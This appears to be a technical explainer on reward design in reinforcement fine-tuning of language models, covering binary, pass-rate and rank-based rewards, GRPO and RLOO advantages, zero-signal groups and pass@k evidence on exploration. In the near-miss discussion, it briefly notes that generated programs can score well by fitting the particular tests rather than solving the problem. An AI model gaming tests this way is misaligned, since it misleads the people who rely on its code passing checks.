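# Binary, partial-credit and rank-based rewards in reinforcement fine-tuning, and how each shapes exploration

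## What are binary, partial-credit and rank-based rewards, and how do they change a model?

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a language model further on answers it writes itself. The model produces several answers to the same question, a grader gives each one a numerical score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use it mainly where software can check the result, such as math problems with known solutions or programming tasks with tests. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, it gives the model no prepared answers to imitate, so the model has to happen to produce a good answer before it can learn from it.

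The reward is the number the grader returns. A binary reward is 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 for anything else. A partial-credit reward gives a partly correct answer a value in between. Rank-based rewards depend on order rather than amount, though people use the term for two different things. The choice of reward affects which answers training reinforces and which it makes rarer. Because the model learns only from what it writes, the choice also affects what it can still find later.

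### The training loop

One round of training goes as follows.

1. The trainer takes a prompt from a dataset, say a programming problem.
2. The model writes a group of responses to that prompt. Researchers call each complete response a rollout. The model picks every token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its own probabilities, so the rollouts usually differ.
3. The grader gives each rollout a reward.
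4. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group and computes an advantage. This is a signed weight, positive for a rollout that beat its baseline and negative for one that fell short.
5. The optimizer changes the model's parameters a little, in the direction that favours rollouts with positive advantages over rollouts with negative ones.

Then the loop starts again with new prompts and a slightly different model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, used 64 problems per step with 16 rollouts each, and Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, used 128 prompts with 8 rollouts each. Both setups produce 1,024 responses per step. One run by Li and colleagues lasted 768 steps, so the model wrote nearly 800,000 programs.

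The model is written as a policy, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ responds to prompt $x$ with the text $y$. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole response as a single action, arguing that when the grader scores only finished responses, there is no need to treat each token as a separate decision with its own reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) calls rewards for finished responses outcome-level, as opposed to step-level or token-level. Binary, partial-credit and rank-based rewards can all be outcome-level, and the comparison here covers only that case.

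### From reward to update

The aim of training is a high average reward, $J$. The update in step 5 follows the gradient of $J$, the direction of change in the parameters that raises it fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more likely. The advantage $A(x,y)$ sets the size of the step and whether it goes in that direction or the opposite one. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over the responses that the policy samples. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a zero advantage calls for no change.

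This works because a trainer can estimate the derivative of the average reward by sampling responses. The average reward is the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's probability times its reward. The derivative of a probability equals that probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so the derivative of the whole sum is also an average over responses. Estimating it requires the reward for each sampled response, but not how that reward would change if one line of a program were different. A test suite, a second language model acting as judge, or a sorted list can therefore all supply the reward.

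The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, sometimes with rescaling. A reward of 0.5 is good if the seven other responses in the group average 0.2, but poor if they average 0.8. Subtracting a baseline considerably reduces the noise in the update, and it doesn't change the update's average direction as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the response being scored. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm in earlier work on human feedback, trains a second network to predict the baseline. Two simpler algorithms calculate it from the group's rewards.

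REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, compares each rollout with the mean of the others. For a group of $K$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

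$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}$$

Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage, so training on a wrong program lowers the probability of its good lines as well as its bad ones.

As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows, the RLOO advantage is exactly $K/(K-1)$ times the reward minus the group mean. Within a group, RLOO and GRPO advantages therefore always have the same signs and proportions. The methods weight prompts differently because GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. With binary rewards and groups of eight, if four rollouts are correct, each correct one gets +0.57 under RLOO and +1 under GRPO. If only one is correct, it gets +1 under RLOO and +2.65 under GRPO. Relative to the evenly split group, GRPO gives the lone success about 50% more weight than RLOO does, and it does the same for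 prompts where only one rollout fails. Some researchers regard this as a bias and drop the division. According to the textbook, doing so removes the extra weight from prompts with one or two successes, which may be the hardest and most instructive ones.

Full GRPO also clips the update so that no single batch can move the policy very far, and it usually penalizes drift from a frozen copy of the starting model. To isolate the effect of the reward, Li and colleagues used each batch for only one update, which makes the clipping inactive, and left out the penalty. If all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, as often happens with pass/fail grading, both formulas give zero for every rollout and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

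### Exploration, and how to measure it

The policy gradient averages over sampled responses, so training cannot directly reinforce a response that is never sampled, however good it would have been. Exploration here means how much the policy keeps producing varied responses, including rare ones that may be better than its usual ones.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model's output layer gives some positive probability to every finite text that the generation rules permit. In practice, that probability may be too small to matter. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $s$, the chance that $n$ independent rollouts include a correct one is $1-(1-s)^n$. At a success rate of one in a thousand, a group of 8 rollouts has a 0.8% chance of including a correct answer, and a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, has about a 6%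 chance.

An update also changes the probabilities of responses that were not sampled. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the correct rollouts in the group are the only direct positive evidence in the update, which affects all other correct behaviour indirectly. This indirect effect can help, since a model uses the same parameters for similar responses. It can also hurt, because probabilities sum to one and any probability the sampled solutions gain must come from other responses. In a simplified setting with a fixed list of possible answers, the paper shows that unsampled correct answers can lose probability even while the total probability of a correct answer rises.

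According to *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide to its training service, a model with a 0% success rate at a task cannot bootstrap to a higher one. This is true for a binary reward, at least if the rate really is zero. Partial credit can still score some failures higher than others, which is the main argument for it.

Researchers sample several responses to each problem to tell whether training has made a model broader or just more reliable. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to evaluate Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. For a single prompt with success probability $p$, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$, so a pass@1 of 5% gives a pass@16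 of 56%.

Putting a measured success rate into that formula gives an answer that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues therefore generate $n$ samples (200 in their case), count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The ratio is the fraction of possible draws of $k$ samples that contain no correct sample. With one correct program among eight and $k = 4$, the estimate is 50%, compared with 41% from the naive formula.

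Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. For example, on a test of two problems, a model might solve one 50% of the time and the other 5% of the time, giving a pass@1 of 27.5% and a pass@64 of about 98%. If training raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@64 falls to 50%. Researchers use the term "sharpening" for this kind of concentration on responses the model already favoured.

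Pass@k needs a clear line between right and wrong. Its counterpart for graded rewards is best-of-k, the expected highest reward among $k$ samples.

### The reward schemes

A binary reward needs only a check for correctness. For code, the check is usually a set of tests. Li and colleagues define the reward as 1 if a program passes all of them and 0 otherwise, so an incorrect program still gets 1 if the tests miss its errors.

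Partial credit is any graded reward between 0 and 1 for a response that is partly right. For code, the most common form is the pass-rate reward, which is the share of tests the program passes. With ten tests, the reward can be 0, 0.1, 0.2, up to 1. A near-miss is a response that earns substantial partial credit without being correct.

Partial credit can also come from text similarity, a judge model or a weighted mix of checks. OpenAI's *Graders*, the scoring documentation for the same service, gives an example in which a model extracts a name and an email address. The email must match exactly, but the name may contain misspellings. The reward is the average of the two scores, so a response with the wrong email can earn at most 0.5. *Graders* calls partial credit "sometimes helpful", and its design tips recommend a smooth score over a pass/fail one because gradual changes help the optimizer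 identify what matters. OpenAI is now winding the service down. According to its *Deprecations* page, organizations that had never run fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers can create new jobs only until January 6, 2027.

"Rank-based" can refer to the position of the right answer within a single response. The model writes a ranked list of candidates, such as possible diagnoses, and a list-position reward depends on how high the correct one is. A grader might give 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and 0 if the answer is missing. OpenAI used this type of reward in its demonstration with candidate genes for rare diseases. Such a reward is a form of partial credit for lists. The grader scores each response separately, so the other rollouts don't affect its reward.

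The phrase can also refer to the ranking of whole responses against each other. With a within-group rank reward, the grader scores every rollout as usual, the algorithm sorts the scores, and only the order enters the update. Choi and colleagues give the top rollout in a group of $G$ an advantage of +2, the bottom one −2, and space the rest evenly:

$$A_i = 2 - (\text{rank}_i - 1)\cdot\frac{4}{G-1}$$

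This replaces the advantage formula in step 4 of the loop but doesn't change the grader in step 3. Choi and colleagues designed it for reward models, which are networks that learn to score text from human comparisons between pairs of responses. Those comparisons record which response people preferred but not by how much, so the order of the scores is more trustworthy than the gaps between them. Ranking needs a graded score, because with pass/fail results it can only separate the passes from the failures, which the binary reward already does.

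### Eight programs under three schemes

Suppose a model writes eight programs for one problem, and they pass 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0 of the tests.

A binary reward gives the perfect program 1 and the other seven programs 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. GRPO therefore gives the perfect program an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about +2.65, and every other program an advantage of (0 − 0.125)/0.331, or about −0.38.

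With a pass-rate reward, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.381. The perfect program gets (1 − 0.5)/0.381, or +1.31. The two at 0.9 get +1.05 each, the two at 0.5 get 0 because they match the mean, and the rest get negative values.

For within-group ranks, the spacing is 4/7, or about 0.57. The formula gives every rollout its own rank, so programs with equal pass rates need a rule for ties. Here, tied programs share the average of their ranks. The two programs with a pass rate of 0.9 hold ranks 2 and 3, so both count as 2.5.

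| Share of tests passed | Binary reward, GRPO | Pass-rate reward, GRPO | Evenly spaced ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +2.65 | +1.31 | +2.00 |
| 0.9 (two programs) | −0.38 | +1.05 | +1.14 |
| 0.5 (two programs) | −0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.38 | −0.79 | −0.86 |
| 0 (two programs) | −0.38 | −1.31 | −1.71 |

Binary reward pushes the two programs at 0.9 down as hard as it pushes down the programs that pass nothing, while the pass-rate reward and the ranks both push them up. Because there are two near-misses and only one perfect program, the near-misses together receive most of the positive weight in the group, 62% under the pass-rate reward and 53% under ranks. RLOO would shrink the numbers without changing any sign. The binary column would become +1 and −0.14, and the pass-rate column would run from +0.57 to −0.57.

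The pass-rate and rank columns look alike because these pass rates happen to be spread fairly evenly. If the two near-misses had passed 0.6 of the tests instead of 0.9, their pass-rate advantage would fall from +1.05 to +0.55, and the perfect program's would rise to +1.80. The rank advantages would stay the same because the order would not change. The columns also differ in scale. GRPO fixes the mean squared advantage in a group at 1, while evenly spaced ranks for eight untied rollouts give 1.71, so the rank scheme tends to take larger steps at the same learning rate. Apart from their signs, the advantages are therefore more informative when compared within a column than across a row.

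An advantage is a weight on one rollout, not exactly the change in that rollout's probability. If a program that scores 0.9 shares most of its text with the perfect one, then under binary reward the +2.65 on the shared lines outweighs the −0.38, and the pressure falls mainly on the lines where the two programs differ, which would be close to ideal. If the near-miss takes a different approach, nothing offsets the −0.38, and training makes that approach rarer even though it may have needed only one small fix to work.

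The two graded schemes carry the opposite risk, because they can reinforce near-misses that don't deserve it. Near-misses count for a lot on the pass-rate scale. For these eight programs, pass@4 is 50%, while best-of-4 by pass rate is 0.92, because a draw of four that misses the perfect program usually still contains a near-miss. Whether a near-miss deserves reinforcement depends on why it fails. A program can reach 0.9 with a sound algorithm and a small slip, or through brute force or fitting the particular tests, as Li and colleagues observe of high pass rates generally. A pass-rate reward gives both kinds of program the same +1.05.

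## When does a pass/fail reward teach nothing?

In the example of eight programs, one passed every test. If it had also failed a test, all eight would have received a binary reward of 0, and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. How often this happens depends on the group size $G$ and the success probability $p$.

### The arithmetic of zero-signal groups

A group of $G$ rollouts contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^G$, by the same reasoning as for pass@k. With 16 rollouts, this is about 15% at $p = 0.01$ and 1.6% at $p = 0.001$. At the lower rate, a trainer needs 63 groups on average, or about 1,000 rollouts, to get one with a success.

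A group in which every rollout succeeds is just as uninformative. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that with $k$ correct rollouts out of $R$, a correct one gets $1 - k/R$ before any division by the standard deviation and a wrong one gets $-k/R$, so every advantage is 0 both at $k = 0$ and at $k = R$. The total probability of a zero-signal group, as given by Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, is therefore $p^G + (1-p)^G$:

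| Success probability | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Groups that contain both successes and failures also differ in how strong a training signal they provide. Koyluoglu proves that the total size of the GRPO advantages in a group is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. In a group of eight rollouts, that total is about 1.5 times as large with four successes as with one.

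A zero-signal group can still move the model slightly if the trainer penalizes drift from the starting model, because that penalty doesn't depend on the reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a run on 190 math problems, each of which a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The penalty dominated the updates and mainly held the model near its starting point.

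### No direction is different from discouragement

A pass/fail reward gives every failure 0, so it doesn't distinguish better failures from worse ones. This is easy to confuse with discouraging exploration, which would take negative advantages. When every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero, so the rewards don't make any of those attempts more or less likely.

The pressure starts once a rollout succeeds. In the group with one perfect program, each of the other seven got −0.38, whether it repeated a familiar mistake or tried something new. In RLOO, the mean reward of the other rollouts is an unbiased estimate of $p$, so a rollout that uses an approach with success rate $s$ has an expected advantage of $s - p$. Suppose a model uses algebra on a geometry problem half the time and succeeds in 60% of those attempts, and uses a diagram the other half and succeeds in 10%. Then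 $p$ is 35%, and the expected advantages are +0.25 for algebra and −0.25 for diagrams. Training makes diagrams rarer, although they sometimes work and might work better with practice. If neither approach ever worked, both advantages would be zero.

*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Kong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a habit that may have faded in this way. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write proofs with a textbook available. A correct proof earned +1 and anything else earned −1, which gives the same GRPO advantages as 1 and 0. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 74.9%, but the share of attempts that consulted the textbook fell from 36.9% to 6.7%. Before training, the model did slightly worse with access to the book than without it, so consulting it may well have been a below-average approach at first. Kong and colleagues suggest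 another cause, that a stronger model needs the book less.

The habit of consulting the book was worth keeping. With a bonus for correct proofs that had used it, the model consulted the book in 79.9% of attempts and accuracy reached 77.0%. About half of the model's proofs were correct from the start, so this is evidence that a pass/fail reward can discourage a useful habit when successes are common. It is only weak evidence about problems that the model never solves.

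### Small reward variance means a small gradient

With unlimited rollouts, zero-signal groups would disappear for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. The gradient could still be tiny. For a binary reward, the exact gradient of the success probability is

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p(1-p)\left(\bar g_{\text{correct}} - \bar g_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

where $\bar g_{\text{correct}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{wrong}}$ are the averages of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over correct and wrong responses. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the reward. It is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.001 at $p = 0.001$.

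Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a bound for any reward between −1 and 1. If $V$ is the average reward on a prompt, then

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta V \rVert \le 6\,L\,\gamma \cdot \text{std}(r)^{2/3}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the output in tokens, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the model's token scores respond to its parameters. The bound holds however low the average reward is, so a model can be far from optimal and still barely change in training. It also applies to graded rewards, so a judge that gives every likely response about 0.3 provides as little signal as a test suite that fails them all.

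The experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, both small, old models. In three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark, many prompts had a low average reward that barely varied between answers, and reinforcement fine-tuning improved those prompts little. Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and adding a bonus for randomness did not adequately fix this. A short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand worked better. On some datasets, prepared answers for 1% of the prompts let the later reinforcement phase reach 96% of the reward it reached with answers for all prompts.

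The follow-up by Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, uses this to derive a lower bound on training time. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the lower bound ten times higher. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one that spreads its scores further apart. The theory assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported it.

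A correctness check can be accurate on every attempt and still provide little training signal, because a model that almost never solves a problem gets the same reward on almost every attempt. The variance of the reward depends on the policy as well as the reward function, so a test suite that works well for one model may be useless for a weaker one.

### How common zero-signal groups are

In recent runs on math problems, roughly half of all groups of eight carried no signal. Koyluoglu had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, try 37,970 competition-style problems eight times each before training. It failed all eight attempts on 34.3% of them and solved 17.1% every time. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that 58.8% of 16,882 recorded steps produced zero-signal groups during training on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in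 training.

A rise in the share of problems that teach the model nothing need not mean that training is failing, because problems also stop teaching the model once it has mastered them. Groups in which every attempt fails are more worrying. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-fail problems and model performance across training checkpoints. This is weak evidence that all-fail groups harm training, since a weaker model fails more problems whatever made it weak.

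A group of rollouts that all fail doesn't show that a problem is out of reach. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives the example of a problem with a 5% success probability. All eight rollouts in a group would fail 66% of the time, yet 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked 156 problems across five training runs, all of which earlier work had labelled unlearnable. The problems gave no signal in 68.2% of their appearances, but every one produced a group with both passes and failures at least once.

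### Larger groups and better-chosen prompts

The simplest remedy is to sample more rollouts per prompt. In Koyluoglu's runs, the share of zero-signal groups was 62% with 4 rollouts per prompt, 48% with 8, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32. The returns diminish because most of these groups come from problems with $p$ close to 0 or 1, where even large groups often give no signal (see the table above). Larger groups also mean fewer prompts when the number of rollouts per step is fixed. With 128 rollouts per step, going from 32 prompts with 4 rollouts each to 4 prompts with 32 each raised accuracy only from 40.9% to 41.6%.

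Another option is to discard zero-signal groups, whose responses all receive the same reward. DAPO, a GRPO variant (Yu and colleagues, 2025), popularized this as "dynamic sampling". The trainer generates responses to more prompts than it needs, drops the zero-signal groups, and continues until mixed groups fill the batch. Generating the discarded responses still takes compute, and *COPO* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) objects that this is especially wasteful for small models, which fail most problems.

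More recent methods try to choose prompts before generating any answers. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) trains on prompts with an intermediate predicted success rate, and *LEEPS* (2026) also tries prompts whose usefulness is uncertain. Koyluoglu's version sorts problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. It estimates how much the rewards in each bin currently vary and tracks the uncertainty of each estimate. To pick a prompt, it draws a random value for each bin based on that estimate and its uncertainty, then uses the bin with the highest value, so bins with uncertain estimates are still sampled occasionally.

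Koyluoglu compared these options on 500 held-out problems, of which the untrained model solved 37.5% on average. Each step trained on eight prompts with eight rollouts each:

| Choice of prompts | Accuracy after training | Zero-signal groups in the updates | Rollouts generated per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.2% | 46% | 64 |
| Filtered once before training | 41.2% | 18% | 64 |
| Predicted throughout training | 42.3% | 11% | 64 |
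| DAPO | 42.5% | 0% | 137 |

Prediction nearly matches DAPO with less than half the compute for generation, but removing zero-signal groups may not be why it works. Across ten batch layouts, the share of zero-signal groups that prediction removed had no correlation with the gain in accuracy, although with only ten layouts the margin of error is wide. In one layout, prediction removed 55% of these groups and still finished 1.4 points behind random choice. An all-fail group wastes computation but doesn't push the model in a wrong direction, so replacing it helps only as much as the new prompt does.

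Choosing prompts by prediction did little for exploration. Pass@16 averaged 75.0% over the ten layouts with prediction and 75.5% with random choice, compared with 73.4% before training. The gain came from more reliably solving problems that the model already solved some of the time.

### Reusing past successes

A trainer can also reuse old responses. *RePO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined eight new rollouts per prompt with eight stored ones and calculated advantages separately for each set. For Qwen3-1.7B, this gave 48% more updates with a usable signal for 15% more computation, and average accuracy on seven math benchmarks rose from 39.5% to 43.6%. The largest reported gain, 18.4 points on another model, owes much to a weak baseline. The gap on that model shrank to 1.3 points when neither method divided by the standard deviation.

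Replay can bring back a success that has become rare, but only if the model has already found it. Objectives that give rare successes more weight, such as the one in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), have the same limit.

### Problems the model never solves

If $p$ is exactly zero, no choice of baseline helps. Han and colleagues compare each prompt's mean reward with the mean of the whole batch, so an all-fail group gets a negative advantage instead of zero, but that advantage is the same for every rollout in the group. Each update lowers the probability of the sampled responses, but because responses are sampled in proportion to their probability, the updates cancel on average and the expected gradient on that problem is still zero. Learning on other problems can help, since the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

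Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a path-finding task. The graph has ten branches of ten nodes leading out from a central point, and the model must write out the path to a given endpoint. Before reinforcement fine-tuning, the model never succeeded. Training it with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, left its success rate at zero, as expected.

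Three methods meant for sparse rewards also stayed at a zero success rate. Two of them score each reasoning step by how much it improves the chance of eventual success, and that chance was zero before and after every step. Stronger helper models could supply nonzero step scores, but training then often drove the policy into repetitive text. The third method optimizes the best of several attempts to encourage diversity, but it produced very large negative updates when nearly every attempt failed, which could also drive the policy into repetitive text. All four methods learned a small version of the task where the model started at about 20% success.

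The unmodified algorithm learned the large graphs when an equal share of easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, was added to its training. It reached about 85% on the large graphs, compared with about 65% when it trained on the five-by-five graphs alone. On graphs with only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and stop, and on graphs with very short branches it learned a simple lookup, but neither habit transferred to the large graphs. A mixture of all the sizes succeeded, so a trainer doesn't have to know the right difficulty in advance. This is one small model on one artificial task, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether the results extend to mathematics or code.

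Hints can also produce a first success. When every rollout for a prompt fails, *XRPO* (Bamba, Fang and colleagues, 2026) retries the prompt with solutions to similar problems that the model has already solved. This recovered 15–20% of the problems the model had failed on every rollout, though sampling again without the added solutions would have recovered some of them. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) instead supplies a piece of the solution at the step where the model gets stuck, and later withdraws it.

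A binary reward can work with only a few successes to learn from. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles in an invented programming language, none of which it had solved in 128 attempts. Binary reward alone failed, but it worked after a warm-up with partial credit. For about 450 steps after the switch to binary reward, fewer than 1% of programs passed all their tests, and then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Each step included 768 rollouts, so even a 0.5% success rate would have produced about four correct programs per step.

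### Bonuses for novel responses

The remaining remedy keeps the correctness check binary and adds a reward for being different. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure difference with the model's own internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. They average these over the tokens of a response to get a vector $h_i$, and set the reward to

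$$r_i + \beta\, h_i^\top \Sigma^{-1} h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{j=1}^{G} h_j h_j^\top$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records which directions the group's vectors already cover. The bonus is larger for a response whose vector points in a direction that few others share. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus, and $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible. Because the comparison uses activations, it can detect differences in content that a count of shared words would miss.

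The bonus gives an all-fail group a nonzero update, but that update favours unusual failures, whether or not they are closer to a solution. The effect can be large even when the bonus coefficient $\beta$ is small. If the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, $\beta$ cancels out whenever all the correctness rewards are equal, so novelty alone determines the advantages, which are as large as usual. In a group where every answer is correct, the bonus favours unusual correct answers.

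On AIME 2024, a difficult math contest, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts per problem as its GRPO counterpart did in 256. Across three math benchmarks, it matched GRPO's pass@256 with 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer samples. When both were given many attempts, the model trained with ordinary GRPO solved fewer problems than the untrained model, and adding the bonus removed that deficit.

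## Does pass/fail training narrow the range of answers a model tries?

Training with a binary reward usually makes a model's answers more reliable and less varied. Like Tuyls and colleagues, other teams have found that a model trained this way can become unable to solve some problems it could solve before, but they disagree about how common and how large this loss is, and how much of it the reward causes.

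### How common answers crowd out rare ones

Every correct rollout in a group earns the same reward and gets the same advantage. A solution that the model writes often still gains more from training, because it appears in more rollouts. This is easiest to see in a simplified model with a separate adjustable score $z_y$ for each possible response, where a softmax (the function language models use to pick tokens) turns scores into probabilities. The average update to each score is then

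$$\Delta z_y \propto \pi(y)\,(r(y) - p)$$

Suppose the model solves a problem by a common route 30% of the time and by a rare route 3% of the time, and otherwise fails. At the start, the common route's score rises ten times as fast as the rare one's. The rare route's probability rises slightly at first, while both routes take probability from the failures, then falls as the common route draws probability from it too. By the time the success rate reaches 95%, the common route makes up about 93% of all responses and the rare one 1.7%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast these probabilities shift, but not the sequence of values they pass through.

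The bias toward the common route comes from sampling in proportion to probability. The reward is the same for both routes, so a policy that used them equally would score just as well. In a real model, similar responses also share parameters, so a rare route that resembles the common one can become more likely along with it.

Researchers often track the loss of variety with entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. It is zero if the model always gives the same answer. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, approximates the change in entropy over one update of size $\eta$ as

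$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{a \sim q}\big(\log q(a),\, A(a)\big)$$

where $q(a)$ is the probability of final answer $a$ and $A(a)$ is its advantage. Entropy falls when likely answers have higher advantages than unlikely ones, which is the usual case when the model's favourite answer is correct. If the correct answer is rare enough, entropy tends to rise instead. Such problems are a minority. Among problems that five models solved only some of the time, the correct answer was not the favourite in 4% to 22% of cases, depending on the model.

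### The 2025 finding

The dispute over pass@k began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared trained models with their base models (the same models before reinforcement fine-tuning) on math, code and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at pass@128. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

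A base model could solve almost every AIME 2024 contest problem that its trained version could, and it assigned high probability to the trained model's responses. Yue and colleagues concluded that training made existing solutions easier to sample without adding new ones. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The team read a base model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25.

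Lower entropy explained only part of the gap. When the team raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes token choices more random, until its entropy matched the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Six algorithms, including GRPO and RLOO, gave similar results. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, raised accuracy at every number of attempts.

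More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) cites Karan and Du, who matched the accuracy of trained models without any training by resampling the base model's answers according to their likelihood.

### Longer training, harder tasks and new skills

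One reply is that the early runs were too short. ProRL, a 2025 project that trained on varied tasks for much longer, reported that its trained model solved problems the base model could not, even with extensive sampling. Another reply is that the result depends on the choice of tasks. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training expanded the set of logic puzzles that both a 7-billion and a 32-billion-parameter model could solve. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model fell behind its base at large $k$, but the 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead throughout.

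A model that already solves most problems within 256 attempts has little room to expand the set it can solve. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, therefore built a task whose training problems required a new skill. They taught a model a set of functions that transform strings, then used reinforcement fine-tuning on problems that apply one function to the output of another. The model learned combinations it had never seen, including longer chains than those in training. Next-token training on the same data did not produce this ability. In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that the negative pass@k results hold only for tasks where the base model already does well.

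In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) could inspect every step of such learning. They trained a small model from scratch to simplify strings one rule at a time, then gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions exceeded its output limit. The reward was binary and depended only on whether the output was well formed and on its final symbol. The starting model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts, having learned to combine several rules into one valid step.

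The result also held when Qwen3-4B was trained to simplify logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty beyond the output limit, the GRPO-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024. The trained model also used one type of shortcut that no training problem had required. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports comparable generalization on an arithmetic puzzle, where trained models solved larger problems and used forms of arithmetic expression absent from training.

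However, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that models learned to combine skills only when trained on tasks that combined them. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that even these tasks gave no improvement unless earlier supervised training had included some combinations, which is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues. There is good evidence that a binary reward can build new procedures on designed tasks where the model already has the component skills, but it doesn't show that ordinary training on math problems does so.

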